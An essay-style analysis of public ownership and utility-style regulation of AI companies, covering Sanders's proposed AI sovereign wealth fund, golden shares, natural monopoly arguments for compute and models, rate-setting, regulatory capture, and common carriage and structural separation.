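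Hansmann treats a nonprofit as a firm without owners, a form that makes sense when the people paying cannot check what they get. It suits a laboratory that promises safety, because hardly anyone outside can check the promise. But nobody with money at stake watches the trustees. His theory also covers only the costs to people who deal with the firm, so it leaves out anyone harmed by an AI system who never dealt with its maker.

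### A public stake in the companies

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would tax AI companies an amount equal to half their equity, payable in new shares. The tax would apply to firms with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 and give them all to the Treasury. Existing holders would keep their shares, but their percentage stakes would halve, so the OpenAI Foundation's 26% would become 13%.

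The Treasury would receive half of every class of share, so a founder could not keep control through a class with extra votes. A commission of seven would vote the public's shares and appoint as many directors as those shares allowed. Its goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and its directors could pursue them even if that reduced profit. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a decision but would be one vote short of a majority. But many small shareholders never vote, so the commission would usually win.

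This gives the public income, a large share of management and most of the residual control. It also faces Hansmann's problem. The bill does not rank the five goals, and they will conflict whenever a new data centre would both create jobs and raise emissions. Seven commissioners would have to settle such conflicts for over 300 million people.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that a yearly payout of 5% could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The sum is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or just over $1,000 per person. Raising the cash would be harder, because companies like OpenAI pay no dividends and, under the bill, no payout can require the fund to sell its shares. The commission could still choose to sell some, but each sale would reduce its votes, so the public would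 have to give up some control to collect the income.

Altman's version is much smaller and vaguer. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". One was a Public Wealth Fund that would give "every citizen" a stake in AI-driven growth, as quoted in Thubron's *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (2026). The passage leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out how to pay for the fund. Ziady cites a July Financial Times report that Altman and his colleagues had since suggested that each leading American AI company put 5% of its equity into a vehicle like Alaska's oil fund. Altman had told Sanders that he too wanted the public to have equity but could not support 50%, according to Fortune (2026).

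At OpenAI's latest valuation, a 5% stake is worth $62.5 billion. If the fund paid out 5% of that each year, each American would get about $9 a year. If every company in Sanders's $7 trillion estimate gave 5% instead of 50%, the payment would be about $100. Nothing in the reported plan gives the public a vote. The closest precedent is the government's stake of nearly 10% in the chipmaker Intel, which came without board seats.

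Sanders's bill, S.4825, went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that it had no official cosponsors. The Trump administration likes the idea of a stake but was divided over its form. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children. Those accounts would spread the income widely but also divide any votes among millions of holders.

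Canada went further in October 2026, when it agreed to invest up to C$1.6 billion in the AI developer Cohere. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, told BetaKit that this "gives us a seat at the table to control and build this technology" (*Cohere deal won't be last time feds take stake*). The government has not said what share it gets. HeadTopics' *Canada Invests Up to $1.6 Billion in Cohere AI, Gains Ownership Stake* gives a valuation of $36 billion, which implies a stake of about 4.4% if that figure is also in Canadian dollars. A stake of that size gives very little control by itself. Cohere has promised to keep its headquarters in Canada and to report on jobs, but the government could have asked for both promises in return for a loan.

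### What Alaska and Norway can control

Alaska pays each resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. The fund holds over $89 billion, according to the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* from Sanders's office. Residents do not vote the fund's shares or control how much they are paid. The legislature decides the amount each year, so the dividend is closer to a budget item than to a property right. It was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for dividends, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year.

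Norway's fund is far larger, at about 21 trillion kroner (over $2 trillion) at the end of 2025, and it does vote its shares. It owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, and its rules limit it to 10% of the votes in any one company. In November 2025 it voted its stake in Tesla, a little over 1%, against a pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion. Shareholders approved the package with more than 75% of the vote.

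Norway controls its oil industry through other rights. The government decides who may drill, taxes oil profits at 78% and owns 67% of the largest producer, Equinor. Alaska likewise has a say over drilling because it owns and leases out much of the land. Both governments controlled the resource before they set up their funds, so the funds did not create that control.

Altman's 5% would resemble these funds, providing income but almost no control. Because Sanders's 50% would not, neither example helps much in predicting how his commission would behave.

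### Whether a stake changes the government's incentives

A government that owns shares in AI companies loses money when it regulates them strictly. If a safety rule lowered the companies' value by a tenth, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and the yearly payment would fall by about $100 a person. With a 5% stake, the payment would fall by about $10. So a stake large enough to bring control also gives voters the most reason to oppose the rule.

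Norway has already faced some of this pressure. Its fund can exclude companies on ethical grounds, but in November 2025 parliament suspended new exclusions while the government reviewed the rules. The finance minister had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in the biggest American technology companies.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* also identifies the risk of a bailout, since a government that owns shares has a reason to rescue the company with public money. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund for rescues, but a later Congress could pay for one out of ordinary taxes. B Cavello of the Aspen Institute told Mother Jones that partial ownership amounts to "accepting defeat on other forms of regulation" and leaves the public without control. Cavello would prefer publicly accessible models and a reserved share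 of each data centre.

American Action Forum, which opposes the bill, also worries that directors with the same instructions would sit on the boards of rival companies, and that firms could use them to lobby for rules that keep newcomers out. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors through its votes, but American Action Forum seems right to doubt that anyone could enforce this when every public director has the same goals. A company's managers could also expect more pressure from whichever party held the White House. The commissioners would serve five-year terms and could be dismissed only for cause, but the Supreme Court has been weakening that protection at other agencies.

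The best reply is that the government already depends on these profits. It taxes corporate income at 21%, which works like a non-voting stake of about a fifth in every profitable company, and it still regulates them. An extra 5% would not change its incentives much. This reply works for Altman's plan but not for Sanders's, because the public's share would be far larger and would arrive as a visible payment. Sanders can answer that his directors may put safety ahead of profit, whereas taxing a company doesn't give the government any directors. That is true, but it depends on commissioners accepting lower payments to the public they represent.

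A government that funds infrastructure can also fail to bargain for fair public access, as happened with American railways. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) recounts how Congress gave the companies land and cheap loans in the 1860s in return for reduced rates on government freight. Farmers in towns with a single line paid whatever the railway charged, and Congress did not create a federal regulator until 1887. The paper concludes that public money for AI infrastructure should come with a duty to offer fair access to everyone. A shareholding in the railways would have helped those farmers only if somebody had used its votes to lower their rates.

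### Golden shares

A golden share carries a veto over specified decisions and usually no income. Britain used them when it privatised state companies in the 1980s. The Trump administration took one in US Steel in 2025 as a condition of Nippon Steel's takeover of the company. The veto covers decisions including moving the headquarters, closing plants and shifting production abroad. A few months later, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after the administration objected.

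A golden share in a laboratory could carry a veto over the sale of the company, the transfer of its model weights abroad or the sudden withdrawal of a widely used model. This avoids much of Hansmann's problem, because the public's representatives would need to agree on only a few decisions rather than a whole business plan. It also gives the government less reason to protect the laboratory's profits.

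But a veto holder cannot make a company build a data centre or serve a customer, and the board keeps residual control over everything not on the list, which will be a lot in a new technology. The holder may also choose not to use the veto. The British government had a golden share in the carmaker Jaguar that was due to last until the end of 1990, but gave it up in October 1989, which cleared the way for Ford to buy the company.

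### Nationalisation

Full nationalisation gives the government every ownership right. The state could then decide how to handle problems as they arose, instead of having to foresee each one in a contract. But it would also be the regulator, the supplier and one of the largest customers, with an army and a police force among the users. That is a serious objection for anyone whose main worry is concentrated political power, and a parliament or court would have to supply the checks that rival companies now provide.

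*From State to Market* (2001), a research survey by William Megginson and Jeffry Netter, found that private firms were generally more efficient than comparable state-owned ones. The evidence is weaker for industries without competition, where a private owner may simply charge more.

A government can also take only some of the rights. In December 1917 the United States took over its railways to clear wartime congestion. The shareholders kept their title and received a guaranteed payment based on past earnings, and the companies got their lines back in 1920. The government held the rights of management and exclusion for 26 months and took on the losses, which came to more than a billion dollars. A similar takeover of data centres in an emergency would be quicker than buying them, but the government would still have to settle who pays.

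The Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, and buying OpenAI at its current valuation would cost about $1.25 trillion. The government would get the model weights, the brand and the contracts, but not the staff, who could resign as they threatened to in 2023, or most of the hardware, which OpenAI rents. The government would still have to negotiate with Microsoft for chip time.

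## Public utilities: natural monopoly and price regulation

A government that wants cheaper chip time can limit what private data centres charge instead of buying its own chips. American states have regulated electricity companies' prices this way for more than a century. People often describe this as treating AI like a public utility, but they do not all mean the same thing by that phrase.

### Three meanings of "public utility"

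*Public Utility for What?* (2026), by the law professor Julie Cohen, distinguishes three meanings of "public utility". The term can refer to a kind of resource, such as an essential service that people use more or less continuously. It can refer to a kind of regulation, made up mostly of price control and duties to serve. It can also refer to a way of getting infrastructure built, in which the government uses incentives to steer private companies towards something the public needs.

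These often occur separately. Mobile phone service is essential, but many governments let the companies set their own prices. Cities fix taxi fares even though dozens of firms could run taxis. A government that pays a company to lay broadband cable in the countryside may or may not control what the company charges afterwards.

The case for having a commission set OpenAI's prices depends on whether competition can keep them down and whether a commission would do any better. Even if Altman is right that intelligence is a utility like electricity, he is describing a resource, which isn't enough to justify price regulation.

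### From grain elevators to state commissions

In the 1870s, much of the Midwest's grain passed through Chicago, where tall warehouses called elevators stored it before it went east. About nine firms owned the elevators and agreed on their charges every year. In 1871, Illinois capped the charge at two cents a bushel for the first thirty days of storage. The elevator owners Munn and Scott argued that the cap took their property without due process of law.

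The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Illinois by seven votes to two in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). Chief Justice Morrison Waite relied on Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge who had written about wharves and cranes open to the public. Waite wrote that someone who devotes property to a use in which the public has an interest must "submit to be controlled by the public for the common good". OpenJurist lists this as the passage later courts have relied on most.

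Stephen Field objected in his dissent that the public has an interest in nearly every business, so legislatures could now fix the price of anything. Courts spent the next half-century looking for a limit. Justice Joseph Bradley soon tied the rule to monopoly, according to vLex's *Affected With a Public Interest*. But in 1892 the U.S. Supreme Court reaffirmed *Munn* and upheld New York's cap of five-eighths of a cent a bushel on grain elevators. In the 1920s it struck down several price laws, including one on the resale of theatre tickets. It stopped looking for a limit in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), a case on milk prices, and since then a legislature has needed only a reasonable purpose to regulate prices.

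So American law allows the government to control prices in an industry that is not a natural monopoly. Chicago had nine grain elevator firms, more than the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute. But the elevator firms were openly agreeing on prices, and there is no comparable evidence about the cloud companies.

Legislatures were bad at setting prices by statute because the statutes stayed fixed while costs changed. Wisconsin and New York gave the job to expert commissions in 1907, and most states had done the same by the 1920s. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electricity company, had already asked for state regulation in 1898 in exchange for an exclusive territory. Without one, a city council could license a rival on the same street at any time.

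### One firm or two

Insull's bargain makes economic sense if electricity is a natural monopoly, which one firm can serve more cheaply than two. With C for total cost, the condition is

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

for every way of dividing the total quantity Q into two parts, Q₁ and Q₂. Economists call such costs subadditive.

Suppose a network costs $1 billion a year to maintain, plus $10 for each customer (the numbers are invented). One firm can serve 100 million customers for $2 billion, or $20 each. Two firms with a network each would spend $3 billion, or $30 each. If they compete hard, each will cut its price towards $10, the cost of one more customer, and neither will recover its $1 billion. Eventually one fails or they merge, and the remaining firm can raise its price because no competitor can undercut it. The traditional answer is to allow one firm and cap its price at $20.

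A single firm's cost advantage shrinks as the market grows. With a billion customers, one firm spends $11 billion and two firms together spend $12 billion. One firm is still cheaper, but only by about 8%, and competition could easily be worth that much.

According to Knowledge Problem's *Economic Foundations*, economists used a simpler test from Paul Samuelson's textbook until the late 1970s. They asked whether average cost keeps falling over the whole range of demand. This test misses some natural monopolies. If the network is full at 100 million customers and each additional customer costs $30, one firm can serve 120 million for $2.6 billion. Its average cost rises from $20 to nearly $22, but two firms would still spend more, $3.2 billion in total.

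### Chips, cloud, training and inference

Designing a chip is a large fixed cost that the designer spreads over every copy. Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics chips in 2023, according to an estimate in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026). But Google and Amazon now design their own AI chips, so the market can support more than one designer. Manufacturing is closer to a natural monopoly. A new production process costs billions to develop, and engineers learn from every batch, so the biggest manufacturer tends to be the best one. But an American commission could not set prices for TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer, or ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, because TSMC is in Taiwan and ASML is in the Netherlands.

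Cloud computing is a weaker case of natural monopoly. Most of the cost of an AI data centre is the chips, and the next thousand chips cost about as much as the last thousand. When the building is full, the company has to put up another. Two companies with ten data centres each therefore have roughly the same total costs as one company with twenty. The OECD puts the three largest providers' share of the market at 74% in 2023, well above Synergy Research Group's figure, presumably because the two define the market differently. By either measure, three companies lead the market. The OECD blames the concentration partly on bundling and the cost of switching, which splitting or merging firms would not change. The power lines to a data centre, by contrast, are a clear natural monopoly, since nobody gains from a second set of pylons, and commissions already regulate them.

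Training a frontier model best fits the definition of a natural monopoly. A second laboratory that trains an equally good model repeats the whole cost and gives society little that it did not already have. One company can also produce several models more cheaply than several companies can, as Brookings' *Market concentration implications of foundation models* points out.

If the weights are open, running the model (inference) is hardly a natural monopoly by itself, because the millionth answer uses about as much chip time as the first.

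### Is machine learning a natural monopoly?

In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), Narechania argued that some applications of machine learning can be natural monopolies. Training is expensive and answering a query is cheap, so the average cost of a query falls as a company answers more of them. Users also generate data, which improves the system and attracts more users. He limited the claim to applications where these effects are especially strong, and conceded that the fixed cost of software is small compared with that of a power grid. In those applications, he thinks public oversight usually works better than competition, and he would use oversight to limit intrusive data collection and discrimination as well as high prices.

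Developments since then look more like competition. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, and prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80% over the same period. The number offering the best available quality at some price rose from 2 to 8 in three years, and few stay in that group for more than a few months. A customer's bill may still rise, because an AI agent processes far more text for each task than a chatbot does.

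Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, use this kind of evidence against Narechania. In 2017 Google had the key invention, the money and the data centres, and looked like the obvious monopolist, but OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (word fragments) for its o3 model at launch in April 2025, and $1.25 for GPT-5, a better model, that August.

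They also have an argument about why imitation should stay cheap. In the best-known early estimates, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, a model's prediction error falls with roughly the 0.05 power of the computation used to train it. A laboratory that uses a tenth of the computation therefore ends up with an error only about 12% higher. In addition, the computation needed for a given result has been halving every eight months or so, which means that a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $350 million in a year. If the cost of laying a railway had fallen that fast, Goldstein and Salib say, a second line would soon have been affordable. (A 12% difference in prediction error can still be a large difference in what the model can do.)

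On data, they argue that laboratories now make most of their progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training reinforces the methods that worked. This depends more on good problems than on a large number of users. That seems right for mathematics and coding, but it is less certain for agents doing office work, where records of real users' tasks could be very useful.

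Goldstein and Salib's argument is weakest on the size of the fixed cost. They compare a training run of perhaps $1 billion with OpenAI's 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion, and conclude that the fixed cost is too low to keep rivals out. But a laboratory that trains one good model and stops will be behind within months, so it must also pay every year for experiments, failed runs and research staff, which are fixed costs too. OpenAI's operating loss exceeded its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which suggests that the total is large. Goldstein and Salib attribute such losses to investment in research and growth. They are probably right, but a laboratory has to make that investment to keep up.

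A market that has several rivals now can still become a monopoly. Investors founded six electric light companies in New York City in 1887 alone, yet the industry ended up with one company per city. Korinek and Vipra, in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), argue that as training gets more expensive, a market of a given size can support fewer companies, although the market is growing too. The number it can support is roughly what all customers pay above running costs, divided by each company's fixed cost of staying at the frontier. If these are $100 billion and $20 billion a year, there is room for five companies. If the first doubles and the second triples, there is room for three. Korinek and Vipra also describe a feedback loop in which the laboratory with the best model uses it to build the next one faster. This could leave a single leader even in a very large market.

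The current evidence fits a small group of companies at the frontier, with many cheaper imitators behind them. *Written Material*, a summary of an interview with Narechania, offers "natural oligopoly" as an alternative to natural monopoly, and that seems the better description. Giving one laboratory an exclusive territory, as states gave Insull, would be a mistake because it would end competition that is visibly lowering prices. However, Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, find that compute is still the most significant bottleneck, even though the use of open models has grown dramatically. The imitators therefore depend on what the cloud companies charge.

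McNish (2026) argues in the Vermont Law Review that economists have defined natural monopoly so strictly that it is "possible to describe in theory but non-existent in the real world". He proposes replacing the concept with a five-part test for deciding when to regulate. *Munn* gives his view some support, since the judges upheld a price cap on nine firms without asking whether a single firm would have been cheaper.

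### How a commission sets a price

A commission sets prices in a hearing called a rate case. The company reports its costs, customers' representatives challenge them, and the commission decides how much money the company may collect in a year:

revenue = operating cost + depreciation + allowed return × asset base

Depreciation spreads the price of the equipment over its life. The asset base is the part of that price that customers have not yet repaid. The allowed return pays lenders and shareholders, and the courts require it to be high enough for the company to attract capital.

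Two hypothetical companies each have $10 billion of new assets, $1 billion of operating costs and an allowed return of 9%. One company's assets are AI chips that last five years, and the other's are a power station that lasts forty.

| First year, $ billion | Chips | Power station |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cost | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Depreciation | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| Return (9% of 10) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Revenue needed | 3.90 | 2.15 |

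The chip owner needs over 80% more revenue from the same investment. In the second year, its asset base falls to $8 billion and its required revenue to $3.72 billion. The examples treat all $10 billion as chips, although the building around them lasts much longer.

The commission sets the price by dividing the revenue by expected sales. If the $10 billion buys 250,000 chips and customers use them 70% of the time, an hour on one chip costs about $2.54, or $3.56 if customers use them only half the time. A power company can forecast sales from decades of steady demand, but nobody has a comparable record for AI.

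The commission also has to guess how long the chips will stay useful. Suppose it assumes ten years, to keep the price down, but the chips are obsolete after five. Customers have then paid half the cost, and $5 billion is still on the books. Either customers keep paying for the obsolete chips or shareholders take the loss. If shareholders expect to take the loss, they will demand a higher return from the beginning.

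Power lines and generators last for decades, but a data centre can close or move as soon as its chips are out of date, leaving households to pay for the equipment. In July 2025 Ohio's utilities commission ordered new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay, for up to twelve years, for at least 85% of the electricity they sign up for, even if they use less. This is price regulation of AI infrastructure, although the data centre is the customer rather than the utility.

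### Whether commissions lowered prices

In *What Can Regulators Regulate?* (1962), George Stigler and Claire Friedland compared electricity prices in states with and without regulatory commissions between 1912 and 1937. After allowing for differences in city population, income, fuel prices and the supply of hydroelectric power, they found no significant effect on prices. They also followed utility shares from 1907 to 1920 and found no clear sign that commissions had cost shareholders money.

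The result is weaker evidence against regulation than it seems, because companies in states without commissions often answered to city governments and had reason to keep prices low so that the state would not create a commission. The comparison is therefore between state commissions and weaker forms of control. It still shows that setting up a commission is not enough. A commission for compute would regulate companies that know far more than it does about their costs, and it would lack the slow-changing figures available for an ordinary power station to check those costs against.

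Another explanation is capture, in which companies steer the regulator that is meant to restrain them. Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually seek regulation and design it for their own benefit. Gregg Jarrell's 1978 study of the early commissions supports him. States with cheap electricity and low utility profits tended to create commissions first, and prices and profits rose afterwards. This is what one would expect if the companies wanted protection from competition.

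Capture can also take the form of bribery. FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, admitted in 2021 that it had paid about $60 million to a group controlled by the speaker of the state's House of Representatives, Larry Householder, who helped pass a billion-dollar rescue of two nuclear plants. It also admitted paying $4.3 million to a company owned by the man about to become the state's chief utility regulator. A jury convicted Householder in 2023. AI companies have far more money than FirstEnergy, and a regulator who understands their technology could probably earn much more working for them. Public hearings, published accounts and a state-funded advocate for customers make capture harder, but Ohio had all of these and they did not prevent the bribery.

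### What a guaranteed return encourages

In Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson's 1962 model, a regulated company buys too much equipment if its allowed return is higher than its cost of capital, because equipment earns a return and wages do not. With an allowed return of 9% and a cost of capital of 7%, every extra billion dollars of assets gives the owners $20 million a year above the cost of capital.

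Economists tested for over-investment in power stations in the 1970s and got mixed results. Courville, Spann and Petersen found signs of it, but Boyes did not. One reason may be that prices stay fixed between rate cases, so a company that cuts costs can keep the savings for a year or two.

This bias would be especially harmful in AI, because better algorithms are a large part of why prices fall, and a regulated company would have little reason to look for them. Suppose engineers find a way to do the same work with a quarter fewer chips. The $10 billion asset base would shrink by $2.5 billion, and the owners would lose $50 million a year in extra return. Over-building is less of a worry during a shortage, however, and customers who cannot get chip time might welcome it. The commission could also reduce the bias by setting the return very close to the cost of capital, but if its estimate of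 that cost is too low, nobody will build.

### What the holding companies hid

Commissions could see only the companies in their own states. In the 1920s Insull and others built holding companies, which own shares in other companies, on top of the local utilities. Suppose a $1 billion utility gets half its money from debt and half from shares. Owning about half of the shares, worth $250 million, is enough to control it. A holding company can raise that $250 million half from debt and half by selling its own shares, and a second holding company can buy control of the first in the same way. An investor with about $16 million can then control the second holding company and, through it, the utility. But if the utility's shares lose half their value, the first holding company's stake is worth only as much as its debt, so its own shares are worth nothing.

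The holding companies also sold engineering and management services to the utilities they controlled, often at inflated prices. Customers paid these fees because the utilities recorded them as ordinary costs. Insull's group collapsed in 1932, and hundreds of thousands of people lost their savings.

In the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, Congress put the holding companies under the federal Securities and Exchange Commission. Most had to shrink to a single connected regional system with no more than two levels of holding companies above the local utilities. The number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958. Congress repealed the Act in 2005.

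A compute regulator would face the same difficulty immediately. Google designs chips for its own data centres, so it would decide what a regulated data centre pays for them. Nvidia owns shares in OpenAI, which uses Nvidia's chips. A state commission that examined only the data centre would find its costs accurate but learn very little about where the profit went. Any serious price control would have to be national, and the regulator would need access to the accounts of the chip designer and the cloud company as well as the operator.

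### Price caps

British regulators tried to avoid rate cases. When the government privatised British Telecom in 1984, it adopted a formula by the economist Stephen Littlechild that capped annual increases in average prices for the main services at inflation minus X, where X was initially 3%. A company that cuts its costs by more than the formula requires keeps the difference until the next review, usually after about five years. This removes much of the reason to over-build, and the regulator does not have to audit every bill.

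The regulator still has to guess X. In 1994 Littlechild, who by then regulated electricity, told Britain's local distribution companies to cut their prices by 11–17%. Within months, a takeover bid showed how much money one of them had to spare. He reopened the review and ordered further cuts of 10–13%. In 1997 a new government took £5.2 billion from the privatised utilities in a one-off windfall tax.

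Chunrong Ai and David Sappington (2002) compared US states that adopted price caps and similar schemes for telephone companies with states that kept the older method. The companies modernised their networks faster under the newer schemes, but most prices hardly differed.

An error in X would grow much faster in AI. Suppose the regulator requires the price of a given quality of answer to fall by 60% a year. If costs actually fall by 80% a year, the company is charging four times its costs after two years. If costs fall by only 40%, it loses money in the first year. A cap on the price of an hour of a particular chip would be easier to set, because better algorithms do not change what an hour of that chip is.

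A price cap also gives the company a reason to make the product worse. Customers will notice if a telephone company takes longer to repair a line, but it is harder to detect an AI company spending less computation on each answer or sending some questions to a smaller model. This is another reason to regulate the price of chip-hours, which customers can measure, rather than the price of answers.

### What happened when regulation ended

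In the 1990s some American states stopped guaranteeing that power plants would recover their costs and made them sell in a market. Kira Fabrizio, Nancy Rose and Catherine Wolfram (2007) compared investor-owned plants in these states with investor-owned plants elsewhere and with publicly owned plants, using data from 1981 to 1999. The investor-owned plants in these states cut labour and other non-fuel costs by roughly 3 to 5% relative to similar plants elsewhere, but they did not become noticeably better at turning fuel into electricity.

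So guaranteed cost recovery makes managers only moderately careless. For the chip owner in the example, 5% of operating costs is $50 million, or little more than 1% of revenue. Overpaying suppliers is a bigger concern. Steve Cicala (2015) found that power stations paid 12% less for coal after deregulation than similar plants that were still regulated. A data centre that can pass every cost on to its customers has little reason to bargain with Nvidia. If it paid 12% more for its chips, it would need about $350 million more revenue a year, an increase of 9%.

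Companies did not always pass lower costs on to customers. Alexander MacKay and Ignacia Mercadal found that prices rose after deregulation because companies raised their margins by more than they cut their costs. This is the best argument for keeping price control available for compute. Price control that wastes a few percent is worthwhile if it prevents a large monopoly profit, but not if several companies are already competing.

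Goldstein and Salib care more about innovation than about waste. They argue that nobody can predict which approach to AI will work, so many companies need to make large bets, with a few months of high profits as the reward. A regulator who fixed price and quality would be choosing the approach in advance. This argument is strong for models but weaker for chip time, because limiting what cloud companies charge does not dictate what their customers build, and cheaper chip time lets more of them try their own approaches. Narechania and Sitaraman add that the industry's basic organisation is fairly stable even though the models change quickly. But chip time needs investment too, and a price cap during a shortage would leave the shortage in place while making new data centres less attractive to investors.

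### Inputs and design

Cohen argues that the most serious problems would remain even if a commission got all of this right and everyone could buy chip time at a fair price. In her view, utility law is good at deciding who gets the output and what they pay, but it leaves the inputs and the design of the system mostly to the companies. A local grid's wires, for example, are a natural monopoly whether the electricity comes from coal or wind, and a city can take its water from a river or drain an aquifer. Regulators whose main aim was a steady, cheap supply built arrangements that the incumbents now defend against decarbonisation.

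The AI input Cohen cares about most is data. Much of the text used for training comes from platforms built to hold people's attention and sell advertising. She blames this for models stating fiction as fact and sometimes producing cruel or antisocial content. Fair prices would expose more people to the same faults. Cheaper compute could also make everyone more dependent on very large data centres, when smaller models trained on carefully chosen data might be better. She would require companies to disclose where their data comes from, exclude some kinds from training (records of what held people's attention, paid promotion and the output of fake accounts), and limit energy use directly.

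Her diagnosis is plausible for antisocial content but less so for invented facts. Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that a model would make things up even if every sentence in its training data were true, because some facts appear too rarely to learn and the usual tests reward a confident guess over admitting ignorance. If they are right, cleaner data would help but not solve the problem. How developers train and test the model would also matter, which supports the half of her objection that concerns design.

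Defenders of utility regulation can point out that commissions do examine inputs. Many must approve a new power station before construction starts, and in the 1980s commissions refused to let utilities charge customers for billions of dollars spent on nuclear plants. A 1978 federal law required utilities to buy electricity from small independent producers, including renewable ones, and many states later set a minimum share for renewable power. A commission could similarly refuse to let a company recover the cost of a dataset if the company will not disclose where the data came from.

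However, legislatures had to add most of these powers, and commissions that turn down a power station usually do so because it costs too much. Pollution limits came from separate laws, such as the Clean Air Act. Defenders can accept this and reply that one regulator need not do everything, since a coal plant answers to both a rate commission and an environmental agency. Cohen would largely agree. She says that proposals to widen access to data centres and compute "are surely good ideas", but she objects to treating them as sufficient. A compute commission could exist alongside a separate authority for training data, but it would have little leverage over a laboratory that owns its chips and never asks the commission to approve a price.

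## Duties to serve, separation and interoperability

A cloud company that charges a regulated price can still turn a customer away, give its own model developers the newest chips first or make leaving expensive. American law has dealt with these problems on railways, telephone networks and power lines, mostly through three kinds of rule.

### Three rules and what they prevent

Common carriage is the duty to serve all comers on equal terms. It stops an owner from refusing or overcharging customers it dislikes. English judges applied the duty to innkeepers and ferrymen centuries ago, and Congress applied a version of it to railways in 1887. As Narechania and Sitaraman explain, regulators used to make carriers publish their prices and charge every customer the published price.

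Structural separation bars the owner of a bottleneck from competing in the markets that depend on it. For example, a railway may be barred from owning coal mines so that it cannot favour its own coal over competitors' coal.

Interoperability means that competing systems work together, or that customers can move between them without starting again. American telephone companies have to connect calls to one another's networks and let customers keep their numbers when they switch. These rules make switching easier, so companies are less able to keep customers who would rather leave.

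| Rule | Abuse it prevents | What an inspector has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Common carriage | Refusing or overcharging particular customers | Whether similar customers got the same price, speed and quality |
| Structural separation | Favouring the owner's own business | Who owns and controls which business |
| Interoperability | Trapping customers | Whether customers can connect or move in practice |

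Common carriage is the hardest to police. A cloud company could quote two laboratories the same price but offer one chips in March and the other chips in September, and an inspector would have to work out whether there was a good reason for the difference. The laboratory with the later date might not complain, because it depends on the company.

Interoperability is harder to check for AI models than for telephone numbers, which customers either can or can't keep when they switch carriers. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a common API, so that a developer could send the same request to OpenAI's model or Google's. But the two models would give different answers, and the developer would still have to retest the whole product before switching.

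A duty to serve also needs a rule for shortages. American railways often ran short of coal wagons, and they gave each mine a share of the available wagons based on its capacity. The Illinois Central did not count the wagons it sent to fetch coal for its own locomotives toward a mine's share, so the mines that supplied it got extra. Federal regulators ordered the company to count them, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in 1910. Under a similar rule, a cloud company with 100,000 free chips and requests for 150,000 would give every customer, including its own laboratory, two-thirds of what it requested. Customers would soon learn to ask for more than they needed, so the regulator would have to check the requests.

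### Separation or neutrality

Narechania and Sitaraman want to separate ownership of the cloud from ownership of the models and applications that run on it. The alternative is a neutrality rule, which lets one company own both but requires it to treat its own business and its rivals alike. They consider neutrality second best because the regulator has to audit prices and conduct, whereas under separation it only has to check whether the company is in the forbidden business.

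Equal prices can also fail to protect a rival. Suppose an hour on a chip costs a cloud company $2 to supply, and it charges everyone $4, including its own model division (the numbers are invented). A rival developer sells the answers from that hour for $5 but has $1.50 of other costs, so it loses 50 cents. The cloud company's own division shows the same loss on paper, but the company as a whole makes $1.50. It could keep this up until the rival closed. It would then lose the $2 it earns on each hour it sells to the rival, so driving the rival out is profitable only if the company can charge more for answers later.

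Separation also has a drawback, since a company that designs its chips, data centres and models together can tailor them to one another. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore suggest that regulators could leave chips and cloud together and separate only the layers above. They would also keep a duty to serve after separation, because a cloud company with no models of its own could still choose which customers to serve.

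#### The railways' coal

The main historical example of separation is the commodities clause in the Hepburn Act of 1906, which took effect in 1908. It barred railways from carrying goods other than timber across state lines if they had produced the goods, owned them or had "any interest, direct or indirect" in them. Congress was thinking mainly of the Pennsylvania railways that owned most of the country's hard coal and competed with the independent mines whose coal they carried.

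Narechania and Sitaraman describe the clause as a ban on carrying goods from any company in which the railway had a stake. The Supreme Court read it much more narrowly in 1909. It held that owning shares in a coal company did not give a railway an interest in the coal, and that a railway could mine coal itself if it sold the coal before carrying it.

The railways took advantage of this. The Lackawanna's managers set up a coal company, offered its shares to the railway's shareholders and had the new company buy the railway's coal at the mine. The Court struck down that contract in 1915 because the buyer was not really independent of the railway. But in 1936 it allowed a railway to carry steel for its own parent, U.S. Steel, and in a similar case in 1948 it declined to overturn that ruling.

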